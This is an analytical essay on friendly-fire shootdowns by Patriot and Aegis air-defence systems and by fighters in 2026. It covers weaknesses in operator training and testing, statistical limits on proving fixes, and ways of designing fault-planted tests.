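Crews trained in the usual way still attacked friendly aircraft with the new software, and the Army would have sent the same combination to war. This result does not prove that the software or the Fire Coordination Center was useless. Hawley warned that poor training would undermine the test, because nobody could tell whether a mistake came from the design or from soldiers who had not learned to use it. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators needed more training for PDB-6 than the Army's standard provided.

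Hawley gives no count of the mistakes, so his account cannot show whether PDB-6 made them rarer than the old software did.

The Army then considered a conditional release, which lets units use equipment before it has met every requirement. Hawley writes that the request contained the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly left out the operators' mistakes and the training problems. He had a stake in the matter because the request left out his own team's findings, but the Evaluation Center's conclusion supports him on training.

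The Army's categories made the omission easier, because test planners classed soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue rather than as part of the system's performance. They concentrated on hardware and software, and preferred to assess operators with questionnaires. An operator who unknowingly shot down a friendly aircraft in the simulation could honestly give the display the highest rating. Earlier evaluators had often dismissed human errors as training problems to fix later, and Hawley found that most were never fixed.

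#### What had changed by 2017

Ten years later, Hawley credited the Army with several improvements. It had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added more oversight of firing decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to query the system to check a label. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

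Similar incidents also continued in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for. This suggests crews had learned to recognise the mistakes of 2003 but not how to doubt an unfamiliar label. Hawley again gives no numbers, and his judgement is almost ten years old, so it is weak evidence about today's crews.

He also explains that a bad test result may change little because most serious testing happens just before a deadline for approving the system, when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to redo it. If testers then discover that crews accept false tracks, managers can still add a warning to the manual or promise more training, but they can seldom redesign the display. An early trial with a rough prototype and a few experienced crews would be less realistic, but designers could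 still use its results.

In the longer term, the Army plans to replace Patriot's control cabins with the Integrated Battle Command System, which combines data from different kinds of radar and was approved for full production in 2023. A crew that can compare two different radars has a better chance of noticing a false track than the three Patriot units that agreed with one another in 2003. But a shared picture can also spread one wrong label to every command post, and the production approval is not evidence of how often crews would act on such a label.

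### The Navy's repairs after the *Gettysburg*

The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis software since the *Gettysburg* incident, officials told The War Zone in December 2025. They said sustained combat involving more than 30 surface warships had exposed a number of these faults. The Navy also started 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation.

The repairs were still unfinished a year after the shootdown. One official said of the fleet-wide IFF fault that the Navy was "on a path to burn down that technical debt". An aircraft's encrypted Mode 5 reply helps a crew only if it appears on the right track on the screen, and sailors on the *Gettysburg* had reported that it sometimes did not. Even with Mode 5 in place of Mode 4, ships could therefore make a similar mistake until that display fault is fixed.

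The officials gave no measure of whether the money or the training had worked. The amount spent and the number of initiatives show effort, but not whether the next crew was any safer.

The IFF repair should be fairly easy to measure. An aircraft with a working transponder could fly past a ship while testers compare its log of Mode 5 replies with what appeared on the operators' screens. One flight can produce hundreds of replies, so testers would soon have a large sample. They would need to repeat the flights over several weeks, because the *Gettysburg*'s faults came and went, and tests on a single day could easily miss them.

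The effect of the training is harder to measure. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, and they might make the same mistake when another sensor fails. Even with perfect IFF software, a crew can still treat the lack of a reply as proof of an enemy.

### Why waiting for mistakes takes too long

In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. Suppose the Army wants to show that a corrected version has a lower rate, and the test produces no mistaken engagement at all. If *p* is the old rate and *n* is the number of independent flights, a system that was no better would get through the test without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

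**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p**

With *p* at one in 20,000, the test needs about 60,000 flights, nearly one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in the whole war. At 100 flights a day, it would take 600 days. If one mistake occurred during the test, the Army would need about 95,000 flights in total to reach the same confidence.

Even a much better system could fail this test by bad luck:

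| True rate of the corrected system | Chance of 60,000 flights without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (no improvement) | 5% |
| 1 in 40,000 (twice as good) | 22% |
| 1 in 200,000 (ten times as good) | 74% |

A system that had halved the danger would therefore fail nearly four times out of five.

The old rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only two events. If the mistakes were independent, the true rate in 2003 could have been anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Testers could therefore prove that the new rate was below one in 20,000 without proving that the rate had fallen.

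A war without a mistaken engagement is weak evidence that a correction worked, for the same reason. If Patriot had not improved and fought another war like that of 2003, there would still be about a 14% chance that it would shoot down no friendly aircraft.

A computer can simulate 60,000 flights quickly, but the simulated aircraft will have working transponders and clean tracks unless somebody programs them otherwise. A simulation without faults could produce a perfect score because it left out the conditions in which Patriot makes mistakes, so testers have to decide which faults to include.

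### Planting the faults

Planting faults on purpose also makes the test much smaller, because testers can measure the software and the crew separately:

**rate of mistaken attacks = rate of false hostile labels × share of those labels that the crew fails to stop**

If the software wrongly labels one friendly flight in 2,000 as hostile and the crew fails to stop one in ten of the resulting engagements, one friendly flight in 20,000 will be mistakenly attacked. Testers can check the software without a crew by running recorded air traffic through it. If it processes about 6,000 friendly flights without a false label, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 2,000. They can then test crews by presenting a false label in every trial. If 29 trials pass without a mistaken attack, testers can be 95% confident that crews fail less than one time in ten, since crews that failed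 one time in ten would have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing all 29.

These 6,029 trials would replace the original 60,000, and only 29 of them would need a crew. But each part has up to a 5% chance of misleading the testers, so they can be only about 90% confident in the combined result.

The planted labels must also resemble the mistakes the software makes. If the software mostly mislabels jets with broken IFF, but the testers plant false tracks with an obvious contradiction on the screen, the crews will look better than they are. Testers would learn little about other crews from twenty-nine trials with one excellent crew, so they should spread the trials across many crews.

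Past incidents are a good source of faults to plant:

| Planted fault | What to measure | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| A false missile track | How many crews attack it, and whether they look at the contrary evidence | F/A-18, 2003 |
| IFF that fails during a watch | How long it takes someone to notice, and how many silent friends the crew attacks | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
| A lost link to headquarters | Whether the crew finds another source or fires without one | Tornado, 2003 |
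| A warning that arrives after launch | How long it takes for a stop to reach the weapon and work | *Gettysburg*, second jet |

For the times in this table, testers should report the slowest crews as well as the average, as with drivers' takeover times.

Faults can also occur together. Ten possible faults make 1,024 combinations, including the one with no fault, and testing each combination 29 times would take almost 30,000 trials. Testing each fault alone and in every pair would take about 1,600. That is a reasonable compromise, but it would miss cases like the *Gettysburg* incident, in which more than two things went wrong at once. Testers should add a few such combinations from real operations.

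#### Keeping the test honest

The test, like a replay of an incident, has to include real attackers, and testers should count how many the crew misses or engages too late. Software changes need the same test. Tighter criteria for recognising a missile would have protected the Tornado, but they could also let a real missile through.

Replaying the nine ballistic missiles of 2003 would be a sensible first test, but nine is a small sample. Even if the corrected software recognised all nine, it could still be missing as many as 28% of such missiles, because software with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of recognising all nine. Successfully replaying the Tornado incident would prove even less, since programmers could have written the correction to fit that one flight.

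The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Tests also need surprises that were not in the training, because otherwise crews may score well only by remembering the answers. Testers should keep some faults secret and replace them once crews have seen them.

Crews still know they are taking a test. If one track in three is false, they will be far more suspicious than a crew at the end of a quiet six-month deployment. Airport security services deal with this by occasionally projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens during ordinary shifts. An air-defence unit could do something similar on a training watch with its launchers disconnected. Doing this on a live watch would be dangerous, because a crew might dismiss a real missile as another test.

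### Two incidents in 2026

Better tests of Patriot and Aegis will prevent only mistakes that involve such systems. In 2026, the United States lost four more fighters to apparent friendly fire, and the available evidence suggests that other aircraft shot down all four. The official findings are much less detailed than the press reports.

#### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March, the third day of the war with Iran. The US Central Command statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation.

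"Air defenses" could mean ground-based missile batteries or fighter jets. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was the suspected attacker and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Central Command declined to comment. Three people familiar with initial reports gave The Wall Street Journal the same explanation, according to The War Zone, which could not confirm it. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

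The physical evidence fits the press accounts. Video appeared to show one F-15E spiralling down without its two tail fins, and a former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the safe ejections suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. But the accounts may share the same few sources, so they may not be independent confirmation.

Officials had added little by autumn. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still listed the jets only as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait and cited Central Command's original statement. The fighter explanation is probable, but officials have not confirmed it. Kuwait also operates Patriot, which the official wording does not rule out.

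If the press accounts are right, human approval did not protect the F-15Es. The former pilot said pilots normally query the other aircraft's IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, identify it by sight. He said even a silent aircraft is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A pilot who fired three times had two chances to reconsider after the first shot, but someone who has just decided that one jet in a group is an enemy will probably believe the same of the others.

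Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. But stress alone is a poor explanation, since air defence always has to work under attack.

#### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. The United States at first treated the loss as a likely Iranian missile attack (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*). Two days later, Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats and that a full investigation was continuing.

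That is the latest official finding, and it omits most of what matters for prevention, including the type of the other aircraft, the weapon, and an explanation of the mistake. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, says it is unclear whether anything directly hit the jet. Iran's armed forces said that another F-16 had shot it down, but Central Command has not confirmed this, and Iranian accounts conflicted.

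Before the official statement, unnamed American officials had given reporters reasons to doubt that Iran was responsible. Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz* relays reports by CNN and The New York Times that intelligence agencies had detected no flashes from the ground. Intercepted messages also showed Iranian officials asking one another who had shot down the jet.

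The early suspicion of Iran shows that misidentification can continue after the shot. Lee points out that this suspicion may have pressured President Trump to respond with force. A mistaken attack on a friendly aircraft could have led to a retaliatory attack on Iran, which had not fired at it.

The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term is less precise, because it could equally describe a strike on a school that a database lists as a barracks. Anyone who counts friendly-fire incidents from official reports will have to check who was hit in each case.

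#### How much of this is automation?

Seven aircraft were lost in the Patriot incidents of 2003, the *Gettysburg* incident of 2024 and the two incidents of 2026. Published accounts describe an unintended automatic launch only for the F/A-18 lost in 2003. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, as did the *Gettysburg*'s captain and, if press reports are correct, the Kuwaiti pilot. How the weapon came to be fired at the F-16 is unknown.

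Banning automatic launches might therefore have saved one of the seven. This suggests that the harder problem is identification, which can go wrong whether a person or the system fires. It does not show that automatic launch is safer than a human decision, because nobody has published how many engagements took place under each.

Automation may still have contributed to the 2026 incident. Fighter pilots depend on radar, IFF equipment and data links, and ground controllers often direct them to a target. If a controller's computer had labelled the F-15Es as hostile, the Kuwaiti pilot could have been in much the same position as a Patriot operator looking at a false track. If the pilot simply mistook them for Iranian jets, without any computer having labelled them, better software on the ground would have helped only if it could have warned him.

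Investigators can distinguish between these explanations by establishing whether the American jets' transponders were working, whether the attacker queried them, and what label appeared on each screen before the first shot. The same questions apply to the F-16, but poor coordination between allies cannot explain its loss because American pilots should share IFF codes and procedures.
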